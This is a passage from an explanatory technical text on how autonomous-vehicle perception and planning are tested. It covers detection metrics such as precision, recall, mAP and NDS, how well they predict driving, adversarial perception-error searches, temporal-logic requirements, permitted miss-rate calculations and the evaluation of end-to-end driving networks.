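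TrafficSignBench has 200 test runs for each type of scenario. A planner that broke no rules in 200 independent runs could still have a true violation rate as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. The real uncertainty is larger because the 200 runs use only 20 maps.

Combinations of rules are even harder to cover. TrafficSignBench focuses on one sign at a time, but its 29 scenario types could form 406 pairs. Waymo's school-bus fault came from an interaction between two requirements, so its software might have passed separate tests of "stay stopped for a school bus" and "don't impede a bus". The planner that learned from compliant driving was trained and tested on the same 29 scenario types, so its score doesn't show how it would handle an unfamiliar sign.

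An unrealistic simulator can cause false failures as well as false passes. For example, delays between the simulator and the driving software can make a car react late. Sun and colleagues reran each failure at least three times, which removes chance effects but not an error that the simulator makes every time. An engineer can replay a reported failure to look for such an error, but nobody has a reason to examine a pass, so false passes are harder to discover. In TrafficSignBench, the background cars follow a simple car-following model and the signs are always legible, so a planner can pass without being tested on reckless drivers or signs hidden by trees.

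Waymo's fix for the school-bus fault passed the company's own validation before release. That validation may have been adequate for the fault Waymo had found, but a test in which the remote assistant always answers correctly would not have revealed the failure of 12 January.

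## Why is perception accuracy tested separately, and what does it say about safe driving?

LawBreaker's simulator gave Apollo the exact positions of surrounding objects, and TrafficSignBench gave its trained planner the type of each sign. These tests show how a system drives when it is given correct information about its surroundings. In a real vehicle, the perception module has to extract that information from sensor data, and engineers usually test this module separately. They run an object detector on recorded sensor data, compare its output with human labels, and calculate a score. This is a model-level test because it examines one learned component and involves no driving.

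### Reasons for separate tests

Engineers can write "keep 1.5 metres from every pedestrian" as a formula because distance is a number, but nobody can write a formula that defines "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains about 6.2 million numbers, and a man in a raincoat produces a very different pattern from a child half hidden by a van. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) reports that formal methods have worked for planning and control, where specifications have well-defined meanings, but are hard to apply to perception because the physical environment is hard to model. Engineers instead define "pedestrian" by example, using labelled images, so the definition covers only what the labellers saw and includes their mistakes.

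Labelled recordings can also be reused to test detectors quickly. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, needed about four minutes to score a detector on recorded data and three days to test it by driving 36 routes in the CARLA simulator. At those rates, one computer would take about an hour to compare 16 detectors on recordings and 48 days to compare them in the simulator.

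Another reason is that a crash doesn't reveal which module caused it. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) ran two existing crash-finding programs on Pylot, an open-source driving system. No single module could be blamed for 47 of the 98 failures found by one program, or for 190 of the 265 found by the other, typically because several modules had made errors before the collision. Antonante and colleagues point out that designers need to know which component is failing so they can decide what to improve, and that a regulator may need to know who was responsible.

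Perception and planning often come from different teams, or even different companies. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (Saeeda and Abraham, 2026) draws on interviews with people at 13 companies, including carmakers, software suppliers and firms that label data. A score on a fixed dataset lets a supplier show progress without access to the customer's planner.

*SURE-Val* (Storms, Mori and Peters, 2023) notes that splitting the system can also reduce the amount of testing. Testing every combination of 50 weather and lighting conditions and 200 traffic situations takes 10,000 tests, while testing perception in the 50 conditions and planning in the 200 situations separately takes 250. But this shortcut is valid only if any perception system that passes its tests gives the planner everything it needs to drive safely.

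Finally, many simulators leave out perception and give the planner a perfect list of objects, so perception has to be tested separately. *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) reports that simulating sensor signals realistically takes so much computation that it hinders real-time tests of the whole system.

### Precision, recall and overlap

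Suppose a detector processes a set of images containing 100 pedestrians. It reports 95 pedestrians, and 90 of these reports are correct. Its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is 90/95, or about 95%. Its recall, the share of real pedestrians that it finds, is 90/100, or 90%. The 5 false alarms could make a car brake unnecessarily, and the 10 misses could make it hit someone.

A program checks whether a detection is correct by comparing the detector's box around the object with the labeller's box. The overlap, or intersection over union, is the area both boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Piazzoni and colleagues give the overlap thresholds of one well-known benchmark as 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians.

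The same position error lowers overlap more for small objects than for large ones. Seen from above, a car might measure 4.5 by 1.8 metres. If the detector puts its box 0.3 metres too far to one side, the overlap is 0.71 and the car counts as found. With the same error, a pedestrian's box of 0.6 by 0.6 metres has an overlap of only 0.33, so the pedestrian counts as missed and the box as a false alarm, although a planner would probably brake for the box anyway.

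A detector also attaches a confidence value to each report, and engineers discard reports below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold tends to increase precision but lower recall. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold changes, and mean average precision (mAP) is its average over all object classes. A perfect detector scores 1. A car on the road uses only one threshold, which Schreier and colleagues set at 0.3, so part of the score comes from thresholds the car never uses.

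The nuScenes detection score (NDS), named after a driving dataset, matches boxes by the distance between their centres instead of their overlap. It gives half of the weight to mAP and half to the quality of the matched detections:

NDS = ½ × mAP + ½ × average of (1 − error)

The average covers five errors, in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes such as whether a pedestrian is standing or sitting. An error above 1 counts as 1, and each error is subtracted from 1 before averaging. If a detector has an mAP of 0.6 and errors of 0.3 metres in position, 0.2 in size, 0.3 radians in orientation, 0.5 m/s in speed and 0.2 in attributes, the average is 0.7. The NDS is the mean of the mAP and this average, or 0.65.

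None of these scores depends on the ego vehicle's speed or on whether an object is in its path. Shuffling the frames of a recording would not change them either.

### The same recall with different risks

Suppose a pedestrian is visible in all 1,000 frames of a recording made at ten frames per second, and two detectors each miss the pedestrian in ten frames. The car is travelling at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h).

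| Misses | Recall | Longest gap | Distance travelled in that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten scattered frames | 99% | 0.1 s | 1.4 m |
| Ten consecutive frames | 99% | 1 s | 14 m |

A car braking at 8 m/s² needs 12.25 metres to stop from this speed. With the consecutive misses, it could travel further than that without detecting the pedestrian.

Tracking software links the detections in successive frames and can fill only a short gap by assuming that the pedestrian keeps moving as before. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) used a tracker that deletes an object after one second without a detection. They also tried a version of the NDS in which half of the score depends on the longest continuous miss, as a fraction of the time the object is present. The two detectors in the table would still differ by less than 0.01 on this version,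 because one second is a small fraction of a 100-second recording.

Piazzoni and colleagues tested the effect of such gaps on an older version of Apollo (3.5) in a simulator. They bypassed its perception and gave it the true object list with deliberate errors added. In one scenario, Apollo followed another car to a red light while that car disappeared from the list at random. Detecting the car in more frames prevented more collisions, but only up to about 75% of frames. The length of the gaps mattered much more. Apollo could avoid a collision even when it rarely detected the other car, as long as each gap was short.

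Brief interruptions were more dangerous when a pedestrian crossed the road. In this test, the system detected the pedestrian in every frame, so recall was perfect, but it sometimes lost the link to the previous frame and treated the person as a new object. Apollo can't estimate the pedestrian's speed without that link, so it couldn't predict that the pedestrian would walk into its path and didn't brake. Piazzoni and colleagues designed this test to reproduce failures behind a fatal crash of a test vehicle in 2018.

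### Do better scores predict better driving?

Schreier and colleagues put 16 lidar-based detectors, one at a time, into an otherwise unchanged driving system and compared each detector's scores with how well the system drove. The table shows the strength of the correlation, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship.

| Detection metric | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
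|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Average precision | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Average precision weighted by orientation accuracy | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Change in the final point of the planned path | 0.70 | 0.65 |

Driving clearly tended to be better with better detectors. The ranking of the metrics is less certain because, with only 16 detectors, the 95% confidence interval around 0.85 runs from roughly 0.62 to 0.95, which includes every other value in that column.

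Metrics based on the planned path predicted driving performance less well than the ordinary metrics did. This is surprising because they should be more relevant to driving. They compare the path the planner chooses using the detector's output with the path it would choose using the true object list, so they ignore errors that don't affect the plan. In a survey cited by Storms and colleagues, 80% of respondents preferred one such metric to the NDS.

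Giving nearby objects more weight raised average precision's correlation with collisions to 0.96 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. Schreier and colleagues explain that this weighting favours cautious systems that complete less of the route.

Two features of the experiment probably made the correlations higher than those a manufacturer would get. Half of the detectors were versions saved midway through training, which widened the range of detector quality. Schreier and colleagues also calculated the detection scores from the same drives on which they counted collisions. A score from a separate dataset, recorded in another city with other sensors, would probably predict driving less well. They also warn that a different planner could depend on different aspects of detection.

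### High scores and broken rules

A strong correlation can't rule out dangerous exceptions. Sadeghi and colleagues searched for them by testing two planners in five traffic scenarios, looking for perception errors that score well but still make the planner break a driving rule, here by colliding. The search program first hid one vehicle from the planner for the shortest time that still caused a collision. It then restored some missing detections and added small errors in position and direction, keeping a change only if the score rose and the planner still crashed.

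One missed detection out of 390, combined with position errors averaging 6 centimetres, was enough to disrupt a left turn across oncoming traffic, even though the NDS was 0.98. Most of the harmful errors the program found scored above the 99th percentile of what BEVFusion, then a leading detector, achieved on real recordings. Simple lane following was harder to disrupt, taking more than 60 missed detections, and the NDS was still about 0.8.

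Sadeghi and colleagues first tuned the system until it handled 100 random samples of BEVFusion's typical errors in each scenario without failing. Passing all 100 shows, at 95% confidence, only that the system fails on fewer than about 3% of such samples. The search then found failures that the random samples had missed.

The experiment proves that a perception system can score highly and still cause a crash, but it doesn't show how often this happens. When Sadeghi and colleagues randomly changed the harmful errors, the share that still caused a crash fell quickly, so each failure needs a fairly specific combination of errors. The individual combinations were quite likely according to a statistical model of BEVFusion, but nobody can calculate the total probability of all the harmful ones.

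### Errors that do not cause failures

Wang, Cheng and colleagues added random noise to one module at a time and counted the failures. They used 100 simulated runs in which Pylot had driven without a failure and repeated each test three times. For perception, they randomly enlarged, shrank or shifted the boxes around detected objects. For prediction and planning, they moved points on the predicted or planned paths. The ranges cover the three repeats.

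| Module | Small noise | Moderate noise | Extreme noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (10%, 20%, 50%) | 1–7% of runs failed | 1–9% | 9–29% |
| Prediction (0.1, 0.5, 1 m) | 1–2% | 15–20% | 39–57% |
| Planning (0.1, 0.2, 0.5 m) | 3–4% | 11–19% | 28–34% |

Moderate noise caused failures in at most 17% of runs on average, with the highest rate for prediction. Many errors are harmless because they concern a vehicle that isn't in the way, or because the next frame corrects them. A low module score therefore doesn't prove that the vehicle will crash. Still, a car that failed in even 1% of runs would be unacceptable on the road, so the fact that most errors are harmless is weak evidence that the system is safe enough.

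The noise also left out the most dangerous kind of perception error, because it never removed an object from the list and its errors were random instead of coinciding at the worst moment. MoDitector therefore shows how ordinary inaccuracy affects Pylot, but not what the worst combination of errors can do, which Sadeghi and colleagues demonstrate. To estimate the risk on real roads, engineers would need to know how often each kind of error occurs and in which traffic situations.

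Wang, Cheng and colleagues used the result to argue for tests that find whole-system failures caused by one module. MoDitector evaluates each module based on the inputs it received, so it doesn't attribute a collision to the planner if perception never reported the other car. It found about 217 such failures, compared with 79 for the best existing method.

Running the same scenario with and without a fault gives clearer evidence of the cause. Tian, Ding and colleagues did this in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), using faults in Apollo's cameras and lidar such as raindrops on a lens or a sensor that a bumpy road had knocked out of position. They attributed a safety violation to the fault if Apollo drove safely without the fault. More than 60% of these violations also occurred when they repeated the tests on a real vehicle.

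### Temporal logic for detections

Engineers can write precise requirements for a perception system's output, but not for pixels. STL isn't well suited to expressing these requirements because its formulas refer to a fixed set of signals, such as the ego vehicle's speed, while the number of detected objects changes from frame to frame.

Timed quality temporal logic (TQTL) adds the missing features. According to *PerceMon* (2021), which describes a tool for monitoring perception during a drive, a TQTL formula can apply to every object in a frame and refer to its identity, class and detection confidence. It can also store the time of one frame and compare it with the time of a later one. A simple requirement could be:

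G (for every object x: x is a pedestrian with confidence above 0.7 → x is still present and still a pedestrian in each of the next 5 frames)

An extension called spatio-temporal quality logic also covers the boxes, so a formula can require an object's boxes in successive frames to overlap. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) gives further examples, such as requiring a newly detected object to receive a class within one second and keep it until the object disappears, or limiting how far the confidence in an object may fall from one frame to the next.

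These formulas check whether the detector's output is consistent, so they need no labels and can run on the road. But a detector can satisfy all of them and still never report a pedestrian, because they apply only to detected objects. It can also satisfy them while classifying the pedestrian as a lamp post in every frame.

Antonante and colleagues compare several perception modules to catch some of these errors. If the lidar detector detects an obstacle and the camera detector doesn't, at least one of them is wrong. Their monitor collects many of these comparisons and searches for the smallest set of faults that explains them. In simulated tests with Apollo, it usually took less than five milliseconds and could give enough warning to stop the car before an accident. However, if every module misses the same pedestrian, there is no disagreement for the monitor to detect.

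### Requirements from the sensor to the vehicle

*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) gives five STL requirements that connect sensors to driving. The table simplifies their formulas. The engineer chooses the time limits t and s, and "poorly detected" means missed or located too inaccurately.

| Requirement | Applies to | Simplified formula |
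|---|---|---|
| R1: Do not collide | Vehicle | G (distance to object > 0) |
| R2: Detect visible objects promptly | Sensor | G (visible and undetected → F≤t (detected or no longer visible)) |
| R3: Locate objects accurately | Sensor | G (visible and poorly detected → F≤t (well detected or no longer visible)) |
| R4: A sensor fault must not lead to a collision | Both | Never (poorly detected for time t, then a collision within time s) |
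| R5: Do not brake needlessly | Vehicle | Never (hard braking for time t with no collision predicted) |

R5 also limits how often the car may apply and release the brakes. This limit is for comfort, but it also restrains a system that avoids missed detections by raising too many false alarms.

R2 distinguishes the two detectors with 99% recall. When t is 0.5 seconds, the detector with ten scattered misses satisfies R2, while the one with ten consecutive misses violates it. But R2 limits only the length of each gap, so a detector that found the pedestrian in every fifth frame would satisfy it with a recall of 20%. Piazzoni and colleagues' results suggest that such intermittent detection might be enough for following a car but not for predicting the path of someone crossing the road, so an engineer also needs a requirement on tracking or estimated speed.

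The simulator has the exact position of every object, so it can evaluate the sensor formulas without human labels. A falsification program can then search for a scenario that breaks any of the five. A scenario that breaks R4 is especially informative because it links a sensor error to a crash, although Tuncali and colleagues caution that the error may have preceded the crash without causing it. Repeating the scenario without the sensor error, as Tian, Ding and colleagues did, would show whether the error caused the crash.

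Perception can fail on combinations of details that nobody would think to specify. In one scene simulated by Tuncali and colleagues, a detector found both a blue car and a pedestrian in blue trousers. When both colours changed to white, it missed the car. With a different model of white car, it found the car but missed the pedestrian. Testing every combination of details would take too long, so the team used a small set of tests that covers all combinations of any few details, such as every pairing of car model and trouser colour. They then used falsification to search over quantities like speed and position.

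### Perception error models

Most planners are tested in simulation with perfect information. A perception error model makes those tests more realistic by adding errors like a real detector's to the true object list, without simulating images. Engineers build the model by comparing a detector's output with labelled recordings. Sadeghi and colleagues, for example, trained a small neural network to reproduce BEVFusion's misses and position errors.

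Piazzoni and colleagues propose that such a model describe how errors persist over time and how they vary with the area around the car and conditions like fog. If a model gave each frame an independent 1% chance of a miss, the probability of ten consecutive misses starting at a given frame would be 1 in 10²⁰. But a real detector can easily miss someone for a second if the cause, such as glare from a low sun, lasts that long.

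The model also shows whether perception is the problem. In one of Piazzoni and colleagues' scenarios, Apollo failed to respond safely to a pedestrian standing in the road even when it had the pedestrian's exact position, so better detection would not have helped.

### Which objects and errors matter?

Missing a parked car 200 metres behind the ego vehicle lowers a detector's recall as much as missing a cyclist directly ahead. Storms and colleagues therefore calculate which objects could matter, assuming the worst about how everyone might move. For instance, a stationary object is relevant if the car might not be able to stop before reaching it. A car travelling at a steady 14 m/s needs about 19 metres to stop, given a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s². Storms and colleagues also allow for acceleration during the reaction time, which lengthens the distance.

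For urban traffic, their criteria excluded only 10% of the objects in the area they examined. To check that these objects were irrelevant, they removed them from the input of a neural network that predicts how people drive. This had no clear effect on the distribution of the network's errors, whereas removing the 5% of objects close to the car's line of travel did. The result supports the criteria on average, but the test might miss an individual important object that the criteria wrongly excluded.

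The calculation also showed that a car may need to detect traffic hundreds of metres away before using the oncoming lane to pass a parked vehicle. Labels in typical datasets don't extend that far, so Storms and colleagues left this manoeuvre out of their test.

Some errors about relevant objects are harmless too. *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) counts an error as safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's decision about whether an emergency manoeuvre is needed. For a planner that follows RSS, a distance error is dangerous if the reported gap is above the required minimum and the real gap is below it. With the 40.4-metre minimum from the earlier RSS example, reporting 42 metres when the real gap is 35 is dangerous. Reporting 80 metres when the real gap is 60 is a much larger error, but it doesn't change the decision.

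### From a collision rate to a miss rate

Oboril and colleagues use this definition to work out how accurate perception has to be for car-following on a motorway. Their calculation considers only misses that could lead to a collision with severe or fatal injuries:

1. **Choose the permitted collision rate.** People on German motorways have about one accident with severe or fatal injuries per 130,000 hours of driving. Oboril and colleagues set a stricter target of one per million hours.
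2. **Estimate how often a miss would be dangerous.** Drone recordings show how often a car is closing in on a slower vehicle or following one that is braking. This is the case 30.8% of the time at 80–100 km/h, 17.6% at 100–130 km/h and 11.5% at 130–180 km/h.
3. **Average over the speeds.** Cars spend 23.4%, 64.0% and 12.6% of their time in these speed ranges, so the overall share is 0.234 × 0.308 + 0.640 × 0.176 + 0.126 × 0.115 = 0.199.
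4. **Divide the permitted collision rate by this share.** The result is 10⁻⁶ / 0.199, or about 5 × 10⁻⁶ misses per hour, which is one every 200,000 hours.

They also ran the calculation in reverse for an academic lidar detector with a recall of about 90%. In 1.4 hours of recordings, it had 3 misses of this severity, lasting 17 frames in total. Counting each frame as a separate miss gives 12.1 misses per hour and a severe collision about every 25 minutes. Counting the three events gives a severe collision every 2.3 hours. Oboril and colleagues deliberately made both estimates pessimistic by assuming that the vehicle ahead is stationary and the ego vehicle is driving at the speed limit. They expect a commercial system with several kinds of sensor to do much better.

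The difference between 25 minutes and 2.3 hours comes from how the model treats time. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge that it gives the same error rate to one miss lasting 500 frames as to 100 misses lasting 5 frames each, although the risks are very different. They plan to include duration in a later version.

The multiplication is another weak point because it assumes that misses are no more common in dangerous situations than in safe ones. Heavy rain makes objects harder to detect and also makes drivers brake suddenly, so misses and dangerous situations probably increase together. The permitted miss rate would then have to be lower than the formula gives. The model also assumes that the planner never makes a dangerous mistake, and its traffic data come from human drivers, who may get into dangerous situations more or less often than an ADS.

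Even if the required rate is right, labelled data alone can hardly show that a detector meets it. To show fewer than one miss per 200,000 hours with 95% confidence, a manufacturer would need about 600,000 hours of representative recordings with no such miss. At five frames per second, that is nearly 11 billion labelled frames. Combining sensors could make the task easier. If a camera and a lidar each missed one object in 1,000, and their misses were independent, both would miss the same object only once in a million. But the manufacturer would then have to prove that the sensors don't fail together, for example in fog.

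### Deriving requirements by simulation

A single permitted miss rate leaves out trade-offs, such as whether better detection at long range makes up for a narrower field of view. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2023) simulates the whole system to find all the acceptable combinations of these properties. Its example is a camera that helps aircraft avoid one another, but the method would also work for cars.

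The engineer chooses a maximum probability of failure and a range of values for each property of the perception system. A program then simulates many encounters for each combination of values and keeps the combinations whose failure probability is low enough. For the aircraft, the program simulated 10,000 encounters for each of 3,528 combinations of field of view and two measures of detection performance, or about 35 million encounters in total.

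Katz and colleagues reduce the number of simulations by assuming that similar combinations have similar failure rates, so simulating one provides evidence about its neighbours. The program learns how far to rely on this assumption in each region and concentrates on combinations that look promising or have little evidence so far. On the simpler problem of balancing a pendulum, a version of the method identified most of the safe combinations after 500 simulations, while the exhaustive search used 4.4 million.

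The aircraft example allowed a failure probability of 0.3 per encounter, which is useful for demonstrating the method but far too high for a car. Studying much rarer failures would take many more simulations. The result would also apply only to the planner used in the simulator, so a new planner could change the requirements for perception.

### When one network does everything

An end-to-end network converts sensor data directly into a planned path or into steering and braking commands. If it produces no object list, engineers can't calculate its recall or check it against TQTL formulas. They also can't tell whether it failed to detect a pedestrian or detected the pedestrian and drove badly. Some end-to-end networks also output detected objects, but a good score for that output doesn't prove that the network uses it to choose a path.

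A common substitute for testing perception separately is to compare the network's planned path with the path a human driver took, but this measures perception poorly. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which a simple network matched the best results on nuScenes using only the car's own speed and acceleration. In most recorded driving, the car continues much as before, so a planner can score well without detecting the road or anyone on it.

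Wang, Jiang and colleagues compared the published results of seven end-to-end systems and found no significant relationship between a system's distance from the human path and its driving score in closed-loop simulation. The rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would mean that systems closer to the human path always scored higher. UniAD, the system closest to the human path, had the second-worst driving score.

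The rule-based NAVSIM score did much better. Across eight systems, it had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark that runs in CARLA. Its progress term alone reached 0.83, while its collision term reached only 0.45. All eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on the collision term, which left little variation to correlate with the driving score, so the low correlation doesn't show that avoiding collisions is unimportant. The driving score also rewards completing the route, which gives the progress term a built-in advantage.

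SafeDrive, the system with the best collision score, ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because they report that slow driving is counted separately in the version of the benchmark they used. Two systems with lower progress scores than SafeDrive also did better in closed-loop driving. The comparison covers only eight systems and uses results from different papers, so the reason remains unclear.

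*iPad* (2025), which presents another end-to-end system, compares 20 saved versions from its training. Versions with better collision scores on recorded traffic tended to drive worse in closed-loop tests. The paper suggests this is because recorded vehicles, unlike real ones, don't react to the ego vehicle. Comfort scores were also negatively correlated with driving performance, probably because Bench2Drive has many hazards that require sudden braking. All 20 versions are from late in training and are probably quite similar, so these correlations may not hold for other systems.

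Open-loop tests may be more useful within one family of networks. Wang, Jiang and colleagues cite Waymo research in which open-loop error and closed-loop failure rates fell together in a regular way as the networks received more data and computing power, but this relationship did not hold across different architectures. A manufacturer could therefore use an easily computed open-loop score to track its own progress, but a regulator couldn't use it to compare manufacturers.

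Companies are adopting these designs faster than they are updating their requirements. Saeeda and Abraham's interviewees, most of whom work in the Swedish car industry, described requirements that no longer match what the software does, because engineers retrain models or change sensors before anyone revises the documents. The move to end-to-end networks makes this worse, since requirements written for separate modules may contradict the new design or refer to outputs that no longer exist. The study is based on 16 interviews and doesn't measure how common the problem is.

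Requirements on the vehicle's behaviour, such as pedestrian clearance, still apply. Engineers can also test perception indirectly by running the same simulated scene with and without a pedestrian in the car's path. If the car drives identically in both runs, the network has failed either to detect the pedestrian or to respond, but the test doesn't show which. The test also covers only the scenes that engineers choose to simulate, and it requires realistic sensor data, since a network that takes images as input can't use the perfect object list that makes other simulations easier to run.
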